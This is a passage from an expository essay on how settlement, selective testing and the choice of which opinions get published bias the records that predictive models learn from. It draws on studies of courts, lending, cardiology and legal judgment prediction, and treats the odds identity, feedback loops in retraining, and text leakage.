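| Settled | 748 | 82% | 60 | 82% |
| Tried | 208 | 44% | 123 | 37% |
| Dropped, or closed without payment or verdict | 448 | 41% | 57 | 21% |
| All | 1,404 | 63% | 240 | 45% |

The settled cases were much stronger than the tried ones in both places, although judges may have dismissed some of the unpaid malpractice claims. The two 82% figures match by coincidence.

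The bottom two rows matter too, because comparing only settled and tried cases can overstate how far a record of trials misrepresents disputes in general. Medieval prosecutors dropped their weakest cases, which offset much of the effect of settling the strongest. The conviction rate at trial was therefore only eight points below the rate for all 240 prosecutions, although it was 45 points below the rate for settled ones. The malpractice claims that closed without payment were about as strong as the tried ones, so they did little to offset the settlements.

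Both theories from the previous section can explain these results. A convicted defendant paid a fine to the king, and the prosecutor got none of it, so defendants usually had more to lose. They had also often seen the events themselves, and may have been better at predicting the jury's verdict. Doctors accused of malpractice likewise have a reputation to protect and tend to know more than the patient. Klerman finds it somewhat disappointing that the medieval data fit both theories too well to show which is right.

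No verdict survives for 68 of the 128 medieval cases known to have settled. If jurors had found all those defendants innocent, the settled cases would have looked much like the tried ones. Klerman thinks this unlikely, because the clerks carefully recorded innocent verdicts when a prosecutor dropped a case. In another 100 cases, it is unclear whether the parties settled or the prosecutor gave up. Jurors may also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman replies that this would have been reasonable only if guilty defendants did settle more often.

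The theft cases show why trial verdicts alone are poor evidence. Juries convicted in 56% of the tried thefts, while the conviction rate in settled thefts was 75%. Defendants had therefore settled more of the cases they would have lost, as Priest and Klein's model predicts when defendants have more to lose. The trial rate alone would seem to contradict the model, which also predicts that these defendants will win most trials. The number of thefts was small, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant.

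### What defendants paid in New York

Helland and colleagues compared 246,540 settlements with 3,849 cases that ended in a judgment, using the amounts paid as reported in New York lawyers' closing statements. They had no measure of the cases' merit. The average settlement was $89,168, and the average judgment was $92,534 when losses are counted as zero. Plaintiffs won only 29% of the judgments, but the winners received $315,187 on average. The two distributions also look alike on a graph if every award is scaled down to 29% of its size. This scaling assumes that small and large claims were equally likely to succeed.

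The simplest interpretation is that the cases that went to judgment were close to a random sample, contrary to the standard models. But judgments vary so widely that the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of roughly $21,000, based on the standard deviations that Helland and colleagues report. Formal tests also reject the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical, mainly because settlements cluster at round numbers such as $25,000. The comparison also leaves out 38,532 cases that clients abandoned. Counting those as $0 settlements would lower the average settlement to about $77,000.

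A more basic difficulty is that a settlement amount depends on bargaining as well as on the strength of the claim. If defendants settled the more valuable claims but bargained hard, the averages could match even though the claims differed. They could also match if defendants knew more in some cases and plaintiffs in others, and the two kinds of selection cancelled out. Helland and colleagues show that generalised versions of the standard models can also fit their data, but they prefer the explanation without selection because it needs fewer assumptions.

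The New York result is still informative because its averages, whatever they conceal, don't show the large gap between settlements and trial results found in the malpractice claims. For those claims, the same calculation gives an average paid settlement of about $462,000 and an average trial result, counting losses as zero, of about $167,000. Even if every claim that closed out of court without payment counts as a settlement for zero, the out-of-court average is about $286,000. The New York cases covered a much wider range of injuries, and half of the settlements were for $12,000 or less.

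### Larger claims and trial

The amount at stake can affect selection even if strong and weak claims are equally likely to settle. Lederman (1999), in *Which Cases Go to Trial*, compared settled and tried cases in the US Tax Court, where taxpayers dispute what the government says they owe. Cases with more money at stake were more likely to go to trial. Priest and Klein's condition for a trial implies this result if trial costs rise more slowly than damages, because a given disagreement about the odds is then worth more relative to the cost of a trial. Helland and colleagues' model without selection assumes that costs rise in proportion to damages, which removes the effect. Lederman's findings and those of Helland and colleagues may therefore both be right, if trial costs rise in proportion to the stakes in New York injury cases but more slowly in tax cases.

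Lederman could compare settled and decided disputes by size and other characteristics, such as when the judge was appointed, but could not tell who would have won the settled ones. If whether a case settles depends only on the amount at stake, the selection can be ignored as long as the model takes that amount as an input.

In a larger test, Chang and Hubbard analysed about 500,000 civil cases from Taiwan. Fewer than a quarter of Taiwan's civil cases settle, even counting every case a plaintiff withdrew as settled. Plaintiffs there pay a filing fee of about 1% of what they claim, which discourages exaggeration and makes the amount claimed a better guide to the stakes than it is in most American data. The courts use separate procedures for small, medium and large claims, and each costs the parties more than the one below it. Within each procedure, where costs are roughly constant, larger claims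 settled less often. Some economists had predicted the opposite because they expected people who dislike risk to settle when a lot of money was involved.

Even when the settlement rate is low, many judgments can come from uncontested disputes. Many Taiwanese cases seek to collect unpaid debts. About 70% of these ended in a default judgment, compared with about 17% of other cases, and creditors won nearly all of them in full. Chang and Hubbard left debt collection out of their preferred analysis for this reason. A developer training a model on Taiwanese judgments would face the same choice.

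Features that matter at trial may also matter less in a settlement. Lederman and Hrung (2006), in *Do Attorneys Do Their Clients Justice?*, found that taxpayers with a lawyer got significantly better financial results in Tax Court cases that went to trial, but not in those that settled. A model trained on the tried cases could learn that hiring a lawyer improves the financial result, and be wrong about most of its users.

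### Evidence from win rates

The remaining studies have no information about the merits of settled cases, but they use more than a single win rate. In 1995, Joel Waldfogel calculated settlement rates and plaintiff win rates in the US federal courts for each combination of judge and case type. As Chang and Hubbard describe the results, plaintiffs won either nearly all or nearly none of the trials where few cases settled, and about half where many did. Chance would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because more settlements leave fewer trials, and a win rate based on fewer trials varies more.

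Waldfogel's results are good evidence for Priest and Klein's prediction that win rates approach 50% as trials become rare, but they don't show that settlement caused the pattern. Prisoners' suits, for instance, seldom settle. If prisoners also lose most of their trials, the reason may be that defendants see no need to pay to settle weak claims, rather than that the parties estimate their chances inaccurately. Waldfogel could not observe how the settled cases would have come out at trial, so he could not check whether selection had moved the win rate towards 50% or it would have been near 50% anyway.

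Chang and Hubbard ran a similar test in Taiwan, comparing courts and types of case. They also found support for the 50% prediction, and none for the rival prediction that one-sided information pushes win rates towards 0% or 100%. They call the evidence strongly suggestive but not conclusive. So many Taiwanese cases go to judgment that Taiwan is far from the limit the theory describes, and plaintiffs there win well over half of their cases.

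The evidence on unequal stakes is weaker. In 1996, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller examined many types of American case to see why plaintiffs' win rates departed from 50%. According to Klerman and Lee, plaintiffs' win rate was 3.8 percent lower when the defendant had more to lose, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Most of the other factors tested in the 1996 study, including one-sided information and disputes about damages rather than liability, explained more. Researchers seldom know the stakes in an individual case, so they have to assume them from the type of case. For example, they count a malpractice case as one in which the defendant has more to lose, even if the doctor is about to retire.

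Peter Siegelman and John Donohue tested whether selection hides changes in the quality of claims. They reasoned that people who lose their jobs in a recession have trouble finding new ones, so they are more likely to bring weak discrimination suits. If selection were strong enough to cancel this out, the win rate at trial would have stayed the same, but it fell. Klerman and Lee know of no other direct test of the no-inferences hypothesis, and they take the result as evidence that selection is only partial.

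### Why the results don't transfer

Klerman and Lee conclude that tried cases are not a random sample of disputes, and that the evidence for more specific predictions is weak and partly negative. The studies support that judgment. Stronger claims settled in the malpractice files and the medieval courts, larger claims went to trial in the Tax Court and in Taiwan, and there was no clear difference in value between settled and tried cases in New York.

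A developer therefore can't measure selection in one kind of dispute and use the result to correct a record of another. A developer with only the New York judgments would see plaintiffs winning 29% of the time. In the malpractice files, claims without an error were 2.2 times as likely to reach a verdict as claims with one. If losing claims in New York were overrepresented to the same degree, plaintiffs would have won about 48% of all claims had every one gone to judgment. If the New York judgments are a random sample, as the closing statements suggest they might be, the figure is still 29%. If plaintiffs in these cases usually know more than defendants, it could be lower than 29%.

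## When does the missing part bias a trained model?

The adjustment that raised the New York win rate from 29% to 48% used a rule that holds for any selective record. We can use it to tell whether selection does not harm a model, makes its probabilities wrong, or makes it rank cases in the wrong order.

### The odds identity

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. Take all the claims with the same features x. The earlier formula from Bayes' rule gives the plaintiff win rate among the recorded ones as P(Y = 1 | x) × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, x) / P(S = 1 | x). Dividing this by the matching expression for losses cancels P(S = 1 | x) and leaves:

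recorded odds = true odds × r(x), where r(x) = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, x) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, x)

The selection ratio r(x) is a winning claim's chance of entering the record divided by the chance for a losing claim with the same features. In the dashboard-camera example, 100 of the 600 winning claims and 300 of the 400 losing ones reached a ruling, so r is 0.167/0.75, or 0.22. Multiplying the true odds of winning, 1.5, by 0.22 gives odds of 0.33, which correspond to the 25% win rate in that record.

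The identity doesn't include the share of all claims that enter the record, so a record of only 1% of disputes still gives the right win rate if r is 1. The camera record held 40% of the claims, and its win rate was wrong by 35 percentage points.

### Calibration and ranking

If r(x) is 1 for every x, selection is ignorable and a model trained on the record is estimating the right quantity.

Suppose instead that r is the same for every x but isn't 1. In the malpractice files, 10% of claims with a medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of claims without one, so r is 0.43. If those rates applied to every kind of claim, the record would look like this:

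| Share of all claims with merit | Share of tried claims with merit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 10% |
| 40% | 22% |
| 60% | 39% |
| 80% | 63% |

The model ranks claims in the right order, but it is poorly calibrated for claims in general because its probabilities are all too low to match observed frequencies. A law firm could still use it to pick out its 50 strongest claims. A patient with a $100,000 claim and a 60% chance of winning could not safely use it to judge an offer of $45,000, because the model's prediction would put the claim's value at $39,000 before costs instead of $60,000.

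Medical researchers rely on this property in case-control studies, which recruit most of the people who have a disease and only a small fraction of those who don't. The disease looks far too common in the sample, but the odds ratio, which divides the odds of disease among people exposed to some risk by the odds among people who weren't, remains correct if exposure doesn't affect who gets recruited. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) gives the general relation, in which the sample odds ratio equals the true one multiplied by an interaction term, r for the exposed divided by r for the unexposed.

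A model can rank kinds of claim in the wrong order when r differs between them. Suppose that 60% of surgical claims have merit and go to trial at the malpractice rates, so that 39% of the tried ones have merit. Suppose also that 50% of dental claims have merit and that insurers try them without regard to merit, so r is 1 and the recorded share is also 50%. A model trained on the tried claims will wrongly rank dental claims above surgical ones. The order reverses because r is 2.3 times as large for dental claims, while the true odds of merit are only 1.5 times as large for surgical ones. If fewer than 39% of dental claims had merit, the model would correctly rank them below surgical ones.

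A feature can also look informative when it isn't. Suppose 60% of both small and large claims have merit, and small claims go to trial at the malpractice rates. If large claims are ten percentage points more likely to be tried regardless of merit, their trial rates are 20% for claims with merit and 33% for those without. Then 48% of the large claims that are tried have merit, compared with 39% of the small ones, and a model will learn that large claims are stronger. If size had doubled both trial rates instead, r would be the same for both sizes and the model would correctly learn that size is unrelated to merit.

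Jiang and Ding prove that the direction of this error is predictable when the effects of the feature and the outcome on selection add, as they do in the ten-point example. If one makes selection more likely and the other makes it less likely, the recorded odds ratio is too high. If both make selection more likely, or both make it less likely, the ratio is too low. A researcher may know whether each one raises or lowers the chance of selection without knowing any of the selection rates.

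### When close cases go to trial

In Priest and Klein's model, the parties decide whether to settle or go to trial based on their two estimates of the case. If a trained model had both estimates among its inputs, S would depend only on X, and r(x) would be 1. New evidence might still emerge at trial, but it couldn't bias the record, because neither side knew about it when deciding whether to settle.

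Selecting for close cases biases a model when the parties have information that the model lacks. Suppose the model's only input is the type of accident. Among rear-end collision claims, 80% are clear, with a 95% chance that the plaintiff wins, and the other 20% are close, with a 50% chance. Among claims where a cyclist rode through a red light, 80% are nearly hopeless, with a 5% chance, and the other 20% are close, with a 50% chance. If every claim were decided, plaintiffs would win 86% of the rear-end claims and 14% of the red-light claims.

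The lawyers can tell from the witness statements which claims are close. If only the close claims go to trial, plaintiffs win 50% of trials for both types of accident. A model trained on those verdicts will show no effect from the type of accident, even though the type strongly predicts who would win if every claim were tried. The distortion is largest for types of case that plaintiffs would nearly always win or nearly always lose. It is smaller in real courts, where some clear cases also go to trial.

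### Kinds of case that never appear

A model that has all the parties' information can still go wrong if no clear cases reach a ruling. Statisticians use the term *overlap* to mean that every kind of case has some chance of entering the record. Without overlap, the model has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data.

Suppose the van's tracker records its speed, and only accidents at 28 to 32 miles per hour go to trial. Plaintiffs win 40% of trials at 28 miles per hour and 60% at 32. Logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds, would give a plaintiff hit at 50 miles per hour a 98% chance of winning. A decision tree, which sorts cases into groups and predicts each group's average, would group this accident with the fastest ones in its training data and might predict 60%. We know from speed limits that 98% is nearer the truth, but both models fit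 the verdicts equally well. A few trials at 50 miles per hour would help us choose between them, even though a thousand more at 30 wouldn't.

Lenders have the same problem, because they learn whether an applicant would repay only if they make the loan. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that a model such as logistic regression needs no correction when lenders accept applicants purely on recorded features. But they add that giving some accepted applicants more weight cannot supply outcomes for kinds of applicants the lender always rejected. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for selection often fail even when the decision makers had no unrecorded information. If experts always make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the record may contain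 no outcomes for it.

### Why a held-out test misses the bias

Developers usually test a model on cases they kept out of its training data. This shows whether the model has memorized its training cases instead of learning a general pattern. But the test can't reveal selection bias if the held-out cases also come only from disputes that reached a decision.

The model that gives surgical claims a 39% chance of merit and dental claims a 50% chance would appear perfectly calibrated on held-out tried claims, because 39% of the surgical claims and 50% of the dental claims in that set have merit. A larger set of tried claims would only confirm this more precisely.

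Developers often measure ranking with the AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. When selection depends only on the outcome, the AUC on recorded cases matches the AUC for the whole population, because the recorded winners and losers are each representative of their group. When selection also depends on the features, the AUC on recorded cases can be too high or too low.

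In credit scoring, Kozodoi and colleagues expect a model trained only on accepted applicants to be too optimistic, since an earlier model judged those applicants the least risky. They could check this because their lender had approved some loans at random, which gave them a test sample that no model had filtered. They know of only one other research group with similar data, which published its papers between 2003 and 2007. Most other studies of the problem tested their methods on accepted applicants, which Kozodoi and colleagues found gives misleading results.

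The same weakness affects regulation. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that a developer who measures accuracy only on observed outcomes may overstate it, and that the required documentation may leave out the cases that matter most for policy.

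The recorded cases may provide very little information about the rest. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3% of those. If none of the other women had cancer, the rate for the whole group would be about 1.5%, and if all of them did, it would be about 50%. The record alone could not narrow this range, but national statistics suggested a rate of 2%, which implies about 1% among the untested women. *Hidden Tails* (2026) shows that selectively observed outcomes are also compatible with a range of values for the average loss in the worst cases.

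### Selective labels

In a settlement, the two parties decide together that there will be no ruling. In many other records, one person's decision determines whether an outcome exists. For example, when an American judge decides whether to grant bail, the court finds out whether the defendant would come back only if the judge releases them.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this situation. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and labels are selective when they exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. The paper also proposed a way to compare judges with algorithms that relies on some judges being more lenient than others. A year later, the same five researchers published *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, on whether an algorithm could make better choices than judges about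 whom to release. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of Americans now live in places that use risk assessment tools for pretrial decisions.

The odds identity shows how a model can underestimate risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants with identical files, 300 would miss their court date. Judges meet the defendants and can partly tell which ones would miss it, so they release 80% of those who would return and 40% of those who wouldn't. Of the 680 people released, 120 miss court. A model trained on them estimates the risk at 18% instead of 30%, because the judges detained more of the people who would have missed court. If a county replaced its judges with a rule to release everyone with an estimated risk below 20%, it would release all 1,000, and 30% of them would miss court.

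Disagreements between a model and a human decision maker can therefore be tested in only one direction. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls this problem from advising a company that made very small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when a loan officer approved an applicant whom the model would have refused, but there was no loan to check when the officer refused an applicant whom the model would have approved.

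Suppose a model would approve 550 applicants. Officers approved 450 of them, and 45 of those defaulted. The default rate among all 550 could be anywhere from 8% (if the other 100 would all have repaid) to 26% (if none would have). A law firm that checks a model against its old files faces the same limit. It can test the model's advice to settle cases that went to trial, but not its advice to try cases that settled.

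In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, usually because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support or because another condition had killed the patient first. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could still give very different probabilities for the others. The experts' estimates are informed guesses, so they can't settle which model is right, but the models' disagreement shows that a good score on known outcomes is a poor basis for choosing between them.

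### A ranking that reverses in practice

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) provides the clearest recent demonstration, in a study of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. The condition includes heart attacks, many of which show up on an electrocardiogram (ECG), and unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by threading a catheter into the heart's arteries. They do this only for patients they already suspect have the condition, and they base that suspicion partly on symptoms and blood tests that an ECG model isn't given.

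Doctors usually send a patient with a normal ECG for the procedure only if something else looks wrong. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be a sign of disease. Schubert and colleagues derived the odds identity for this setting and built a simulation in which 70% of the disease was invisible on the ECG. The table applies their settings to the two ends of the ECG scale.

| Share with the disease | Most normal ECG | Most abnormal ECG |
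|---|---|---|
| All patients | 35% | 56% |
| Tested patients | 75% | 56% |
| Untested patients | 14% | 56% |

Patients with the most abnormal ECG all have a 90% chance of being tested, so r is 1. Among patients with the most normal ECG, doctors test 82% of those who have the invisible disease and 14% of those who don't, so r is about 6. A model that perfectly estimates risk among tested patients will rank normal ECGs as more dangerous than abnormal ones. Its AUC among untested patients across the whole scale was 0.38, which is worse than guessing. The reversal occurred only when selective testing and invisible disease were both present. Giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested patients made no difference, because the ECG didn't contain the information doctors had used.

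Schubert and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real patients. They further trained three existing ECG models on 2,437 visits to an American emergency department that had led to a catheter procedure. The models learned to predict which patients would get a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. On patients who had the catheter procedure, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits without a catheter procedure or a stress test. These patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so the outcome was a major adverse cardiac event, such as a heart attack or death, within 30 days. The AUCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478.

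The outcome changed along with the patients, so selection may not explain the whole fall in AUC. But if the two outcomes were only loosely related, that alone would move the AUC towards 0.5, not below it.

In another experiment, Schubert and colleagues varied what the models learned to predict. They trained the models on ECGs from 18,909 patients at a hospital in Chongqing, China, all of whom had the catheter procedure and a detailed diagnosis. They then tested how well each model ranked the American patients by risk of an adverse event.

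| Diagnosis the model learned to predict | AUC, patients with the procedure | AUC, untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a blocked artery | 0.633 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern | 0.633 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern | 0.613 | 0.680 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.573 | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | 0.402 | 0.310 |

Models trained on heart attacks remained useful for untested patients. The unstable angina model ranked these patients' risk in the wrong order. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those with the lowest scores had an adverse event, compared with 5.7% of those with the highest. The model for any acute coronary syndrome showed a mix of the two patterns and was nearly useless.

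Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to selective testing. It may have another cause, since the angina model also ranked patients backwards among those who had the procedure. The Chongqing data include many heart attacks, and a model that learns to pick out unstable angina from such a group will tend to give heart-attack ECGs low scores. The results for the three American models are better evidence for selection, because those models weren't trained to distinguish one form of the disease from another.

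Legal records could contain similar reversals. A contingent-fee lawyer has little reason to take a claim for a minor injury unless the evidence is unusually good. If minor-injury claims reach court only with strong evidence that isn't in the model's data, the model may learn that claims for minor injuries are strong. It could then mislead the many people who have minor injuries and ordinary evidence.

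### Retraining on outcomes the model selected

So far, the filter has stayed the same. But when people use a model to make the decisions that produce outcomes, each version of the model helps select the training data for the next.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show how badly this can go with a one-variable example. Each loan applicant has a feature x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the other 10%. All of them would repay. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which must lie between 0 and some maximum B, and it predicts repayment with probability:

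P(repay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θx))

The lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%. If θ is 0, every applicant has a predicted chance of 50% and gets a loan. This simple model does best at θ = 0, because raising θ improves predictions for 10% of applicants and worsens them for 90%.

If the lender starts with any θ above 0, only applicants with x = 1 get loans, and all of them repay. A higher θ always fits those loans better, so one round of retraining raises θ to its maximum, B. If B is 5, the model gives approved applicants a 99.3% chance of repaying and rejected applicants a 0.7% chance, although the rejected applicants would all have repaid too. Log loss, a standard penalty for wrong probabilities, averages 0.007 on the recorded loans but 4.5 over all applicants, compared with 0.69 if θ had stayed at 0. The next round of loans goes to the same 10% of applicants, so further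 retraining never corrects the error.

The failure comes entirely from the missing applicants with x = −1. Hidden information plays no part, since the approved applicants are typical of everyone with x = 1. Valdrighi and colleagues designed the example to be extreme, and a more flexible model could have predicted that everyone repays. But even that model could not have learned from the recorded loans whether x mattered.

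They also ran a more realistic lending simulation, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds and credit scores that changed in response to the model. They compared the model each method produced with the one that full information would have produced. Retraining only on accepted applicants gave a model further from it than a method that made cautious assumptions about the rejected applicants. A method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as retraining on only the latest accepted applicants.

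In medicine, a wrong prediction can cause the outcome that seems to confirm it. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient won't wake up after a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. Shen and colleagues warn that if developers record such deaths as failures to recover, their models largely learn when doctors withdrew life support.

An error tends to persist when it leads to fewer outcomes and to be corrected when it leads to more. A lender that is too pessimistic about a group stops lending to it and never learns of the mistake, while one that is too optimistic soon sees the defaults. In litigation, the effect depends on who uses the model. A plaintiffs' law firm whose model underrates a kind of claim will turn those clients away, so few rulings will correct the error. An insurer whose model underrates the same claims will offer too little and face more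 trials. Strong claims that it used to settle will then enter the record, raising the plaintiff win rate towards its true level.

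## What do models that predict court outcomes learn?

Many legal datasets consist of written opinions. Even after a judge rules, the case enters such a dataset only if the judge explains the ruling in writing and the opinion reaches a database that a developer can use. Judges write these opinions after deciding the case, so the text can reveal the result that a model is supposed to predict.

### From a ruling to a database

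Siegelman and Donohue (1990), in *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip*, searched LEXIS, a commercial database of legal texts, for opinions from 4,310 employment discrimination suits filed in Chicago's federal district between 1972 and 1986. They found opinions for only 867 of the suits (20%). In samples from seven districts, the share with an opinion ranged from 30% in New York to less than 6% in Dallas, Atlanta and New Orleans. Across all civil suits in those districts, New York accounted for 22.4% of the closed cases but 38.5% of the opinions.

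They then compared the court files of 114 Chicago suits that had an opinion with 105 that didn't.

| | No opinion | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 68% | 35% |
| Certified as a class action | 2% | 13% |
| Alleged age discrimination | 7% | 25% |
| Alleged race discrimination | 64% | 48% |
| Average award per plaintiff, where recorded | $12,375 | $47,907 |
| Plaintiff wins, out of suits that either side won | 1 of 30 | 9 of 70 |

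About a third of the suits with an opinion settled anyway. Judges can publish an opinion on a preliminary question, such as whether a suit may proceed as a class action, and the parties may settle afterwards. An opinion in a database therefore doesn't prove that a court decided the dispute.

The last row suggests that counting only suits with an opinion overstates how often plaintiffs win. If we weight the two samples by the share of suits that had an opinion, plaintiffs won about 7% of all decided suits, compared with 13% of those with an opinion. By this estimate, suits the plaintiff won were about twice as likely to have an opinion as suits the plaintiff lost. But the estimate depends on a single plaintiff win among the suits without an opinion, and the difference between the two win rates could easily be due to chance.

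Settlement can push the record the other way. In the malpractice files, claims with merit were 0.43 times as likely to reach trial as claims without it. Selection ratios for successive filters multiply, so a record shaped by both filters would have a ratio of about 0.9 and a nearly correct win rate. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different kinds of dispute, but it shows that a record can have a realistic win rate because two large errors cancel. They may not cancel for every kind of case.

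Early rulings are filtered in a similar way. Reinert (2019), in *Measuring Selection Bias in Publicly Available Judicial Opinions*, studied federal trial judges' decisions on motions to dismiss for failure to state a claim. The study found that the legal databases LEXIS and Westlaw overrepresented certain districts and certain kinds of decisions and cases.

In the federal appellate courts, a "published" opinion is one that is binding precedent, though many unpublished opinions also appear in databases. A developer who collects only published opinions therefore leaves out appeals that judges considered less important. *Is Unpublished Unequal* (2022) reports that, from 2008 to 2018, people who represented themselves were twelve times less likely to get a published opinion than people with lawyers. Prisoners' and immigrants' appeals also had unusually low publication rates. Some of the gap between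 people with and without lawyers may arise because lawyers bring more appeals that raise new legal questions. Varsava (2024), in *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status*, held other factors constant and found that opinions by men and by white judges were more likely to be published than those by women and by Black judges.

Choices about which rulings to publish can mislead a model that takes the judge as an input. Imagine two panels that would each rule for the employee in 30 of 100 appeals. One publishes 20% of its rulings for employees and 10% of its rulings for employers, and the other does the reverse. Employees will win 46% of the first panel's published cases and 18% of the second's, so a model trained on those cases will wrongly treat the first panel as more likely to rule for employees. Carlson, Livermore and Rockmore (2020), in *The Problem of Data Bias*, found signs of this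 problem in more than 150,000 federal appellate opinions published between 1970 and 2010. The characteristics of the published cases varied with the panel judges' party affiliations. They warn that research on how judges' politics affect outcomes may therefore produce spurious results.

Human readers make similar mistakes. One researcher concluded from appellate decisions that women often act collectively against discrimination and win more than half of their cases. Siegelman and Donohue checked this against a national sample of 1,106 employment discrimination suits. Only 16% of the suits alleging sex discrimination had more than one plaintiff, and plaintiffs' success rate in the trial courts was nearer 20%, according to other data. A language model trained on the same appellate opinions could make the same errors.

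### Rules written for other purposes

In *Law as a Lamppost*, Freilich (2025) argues that legal rules determine what AI systems can learn, even when their drafters weren't thinking about data. The right to a jury is an example. A judge who decides a trial alone often writes an opinion with findings of fact and reasons, while a jury usually announces only who won. In the United States, a plaintiff who wants damages can generally ask for a jury, but one who wants a court order, such as an injunction, generally can't.

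Freilich cites figures showing that in state courts in 2005, juries decided 98.7% of medical malpractice trials and 92.1% of motor vehicle trials, but only 3.5% of mortgage foreclosure trials. If the cyclist's claim went to trial, a jury would probably decide it, leaving no written explanation of the verdict for a model to learn from.

The rules about which court may hear a case have a similar effect. Databases cover federal courts better than state courts, and federal courts generally hear state-law claims, such as the cyclist's, only when the parties are citizens of different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. A developer could therefore collect thousands of federal opinions on state negligence law and still have very few about small claims or quarrels between neighbours. Coverage also varies by state. New York has digitised many of its court documents, while North Carolina was still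 digitising its own when Freilich wrote.

Freilich predicts that an AI judge trained on this material would do better in the areas of law with the most written opinions. Freilich argues this from the available data and didn't test it on a model. In one of the examples, the model does well on malpractice and badly on foreclosures, the reverse of what the jury figures imply. Lawyers also write about areas with few trial opinions, in sources such as textbooks and appellate briefs, so a general language model may have learned more about those areas than the number of opinions suggests.

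### When the text gives away the answer

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that would not be available at the time of a real prediction. It is a different problem from selection, though the same record can have both. Suppose a court decides a claim like the cyclist's, and the judgment describes what the dashboard camera showed. A model trained on such judgments can learn that plaintiffs win when the footage shows the driver at fault. But a cyclist who hasn't seen the footage can't give the model that information, so her forecast will be less accurate than the model's results on held-out judgments suggest. Selection occurs if insurers settle most of the claims with damaging footage, because those claims never produce a judgment, and testing the model on held-out judgments doesn't reveal this.

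Leakage is very common in this field. A 2023 review by Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride found that only 12 of 171 papers predicted decisions. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* adds that accuracy was much lower in those papers.

In *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured leakage in 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which together decided 33,158 claims. The models received a short description of each claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts. A language model had written the summaries from the judgments, with instructions to leave out the result. The models then predicted whether the claim had won, lost or ended in some other way.

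Human reviewers still found clues to the result in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (26%). Nearly all the standard models did better on those claims than on the rest.

The best model used 5,000 three-word phrases as its inputs. Watson and colleagues used a language model to identify 200 of these phrases that might reveal the result, such as "claimant failed to", and then tested how much the predictions depended on them. The scores below are macro-F1, an average over the three outcomes that penalizes both false alarms and missed cases, with 100 as a perfect score.

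| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Only the 200 suspect phrases | 56.1 |
| All phrases in training, suspect phrases removed from the test | 60.9 |
| Suspect phrases removed before training | 61.6 |
| Law PhD students given the same information | About 51 |

The suspect phrases alone were enough to predict outcomes better than the students did, though all the students specialised in employment law. But removing those phrases before training lowered the model's score by less than one point. Watson and colleagues conclude that models rely on phrases that give away the outcome when these are available, but that judgments remain usable if researchers check them for leakage first.

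The second conclusion depends on whether the list contains the phrases that reveal the outcome. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently checked 30 phrases and agreed on 73% of them. The language model's answers matched the candidate's on 67% and the professor's on only 53%. One phrase on the list, "unauthorised deduction from", looks like part of the name of an ordinary claim for unpaid wages, which a claimant would know from the start. The list therefore probably includes some legitimate information and misses some phrases that do reveal the outcome. A judge's choice of facts can also hint at the result without any such phrase.

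A better test would use documents from before the decision instead of the judgment. Watson and colleagues cite a 2021 study that did this for the European Court of Human Rights and found that performance fell. Part of the fall may be because early documents can lack facts that the court properly relied on. Such documents are also rarely available in bulk. Even with them, a large language model's forecast may draw on the decision, or news about it, from the model's original training data.

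### Forecasts from the filings alone

Lera and colleagues, who count settlement as a third outcome, also guard against leakage. Their model makes a new forecast at each filing or court order, using only what was on file by then. The data cover 102,721 cases filed between 1996 and 2022, with 835,190 filings and court orders.

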